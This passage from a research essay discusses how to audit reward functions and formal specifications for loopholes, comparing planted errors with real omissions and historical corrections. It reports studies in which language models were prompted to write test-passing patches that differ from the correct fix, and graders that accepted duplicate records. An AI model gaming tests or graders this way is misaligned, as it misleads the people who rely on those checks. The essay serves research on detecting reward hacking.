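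The number of real flaws that an audit finds also depends on which model does the search. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%). Given the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, and on 35 different tasks across the three. Some of the differences in behavior may be harmless, but the increase shows that any list of known flaws is biased towards those that current searches can find.

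### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The most serious objection to planting errors is that real loopholes often come from something the author never considered. Suppose the warehouse robot parks in front of a fire exit while it waits for requests. The author wrote G(request → F delivered) ∧ G ¬blocking, where "blocking" refers only to the panel, and never thought about exits. Changing operators, swapping variables and deleting clauses will not produce a mutant whose planted loophole involves fire exits. The reference also permits the behaviour, so if a search reports it, the checking software will reject it.

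There is good evidence that unstated requirements matter. Veritas writes graders and also supplies a library of 19,603 rules that tasks tend to leave unstated. For example, a refund may require prior confirmation even if the task doesn't mention it. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the team measured agreement between Veritas's graders and the official ones on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the library lowered agreement from 0.79 to 0.47, a much larger difference than the 0.08 or less between repeated runs.

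One way to plant errors that resemble real omissions is to delete clauses from a richer specification. If the reference specification includes G ¬exit_blocked, deleting that clause leaves the same formula that an author who forgot it would have written. The search takes only the formula as input, so its results don't depend on whether somebody removed the clause or never thought of it. Agrawal's experiment with weakened program specifications used this approach.

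Abrich added a check that counts the new records to each of the two sets of app tasks whose graders accepted duplicates. The repaired graders rejected all six duplicate runs and still accepted the six correct ones. Deleting the new check from a repaired grader would restore the original flaw, so in this case the planted error would be the same as the real one.

An experimenter can delete only what somebody once wrote down. Considerations that have never occurred to anyone are missing from even the most complete reference, and they may be the ones a search is least likely to find. The simulator may omit them too. If nobody has thought about exits, for example, the simulator may not contain any, and no search that relies on it will find the loophole. A language-model agent may notice that the formula never uses a variable for blocked exits, but if the simulator has that variable, somebody has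 already thought about exits.

An experimenter can reduce this gap by collecting requirements from people with different jobs, such as a warehouse worker, a safety inspector and an engineer, or from a library of rules like the one in Veritas. The experimenter can also give the simulator many variables that no requirement mentions, so that an unused variable is no longer a clue. A frame condition, such as "leave every other object where it was", can help by forbidding some side effects that no one has listed. It needs exceptions, since the robot has to open doors and use up its battery, and each exception is another chance to make a mistake.

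Researchers can also estimate how steeply the detection rate falls as requirements become less obvious. They could ask five people to write requirements for the same robot independently, merge the lists into one reference, and record how many of the five thought of each clause. They would then delete the clauses one at a time and run the search. If it finds 80% of the loopholes when all five people had thought of the clause but only 40% when just one had, the rate for clauses that none of them thought of is probably lower still. The experiment can't measure how much lower, but it would show whether a high overall rate depends on obvious omissions.

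### Testing the search on historical errors

The most direct way to find out whether planted errors are realistic is to run the same search on errors that authors really made and later corrected. The experiment needs the specification before and after each correction:

1. Search version histories and bug reports for corrected specifications. Record who found each error and how.
2. Separate the correction from any other changes made at the same time.
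3. Treat the corrected version as the reference and the old version as the mutant. Keep the pair only if a witness shows that the old version has a reachable loophole.
4. Plant errors in the same corrected specifications, so that both sets involve the same environments and similar formulas.
5. Mix the two sets, run the search on all of them with the same budget, and compare the detection rates.

Just and colleagues provide a model for the first two steps. They began with 1,179 revisions that developers had marked as bug fixes. After they removed those that would not compile or whose faults they could not reproduce, 437 remained. They could isolate the fix in 357 of these, or 30% of the original revisions. The percentage will probably be lower for specifications, because some corrections relax a requirement that was too strict and so don't close a loophole.

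Isolating the correction matters because real revisions often include other changes, and a search could otherwise get credit for finding behaviour that violates the new specification but that nobody had considered wrong. Rajan compared patches that agents had written for two sets of programming tasks. In one set, the reference solution only reversed an injected bug. In the other, it came from a real revision. In the first set, 41% of the patches differed from the reference only in ways that the task had not asked about, compared with 59% in the second.

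Benchmark repairs are a promising source of pairs, because an old grader can serve as the mutant and its repaired version as the reference. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software tasks, repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks in 404 hours of engineers' time. But the repairs need checking, because one-shot attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from the new version. For temporal formulas, the experimenter will probably have to collect corrections from organisations that use such formulas.

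A small collection of historical errors will give only a rough answer. Suppose the search finds 75% of 200 planted errors but 60% of 40 historical ones. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it could be due to chance. With 100 historical errors, the margin would be about 11 points. At the yield that Just and colleagues achieved, collecting 100 would take about 330 candidate corrections.

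Historical errors are also biased, because a collection of them includes only those that somebody noticed. If a similar search found them, the detection rate will be too high. Errors found through accidents, complaints or a colleague's review make a fairer test. If a correction is public, a language model may have seen the corrected version in training, so errors with private or very recent corrections are better.

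The experimenter should also note whether any of the mutation operators could have produced each historical error. If the search mainly misses errors that no operator could have produced, the list of operators is too short. If it misses many historical errors of the same kinds as the planted ones, the planted examples are too easy, perhaps because they sit in clauses that matter in every run. Scoring syntactic and semantic mutants separately would show which set has a detection rate closer to that of the historical errors.

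Running the experiment with several searches would show whether planted errors rank the searches in the same order as historical errors do. If so, planted errors would be good enough for choosing between searches, even if they are easier to find than historical ones. But if they are easier to find, their detection rate would give a wrong estimate of how many loopholes remain.
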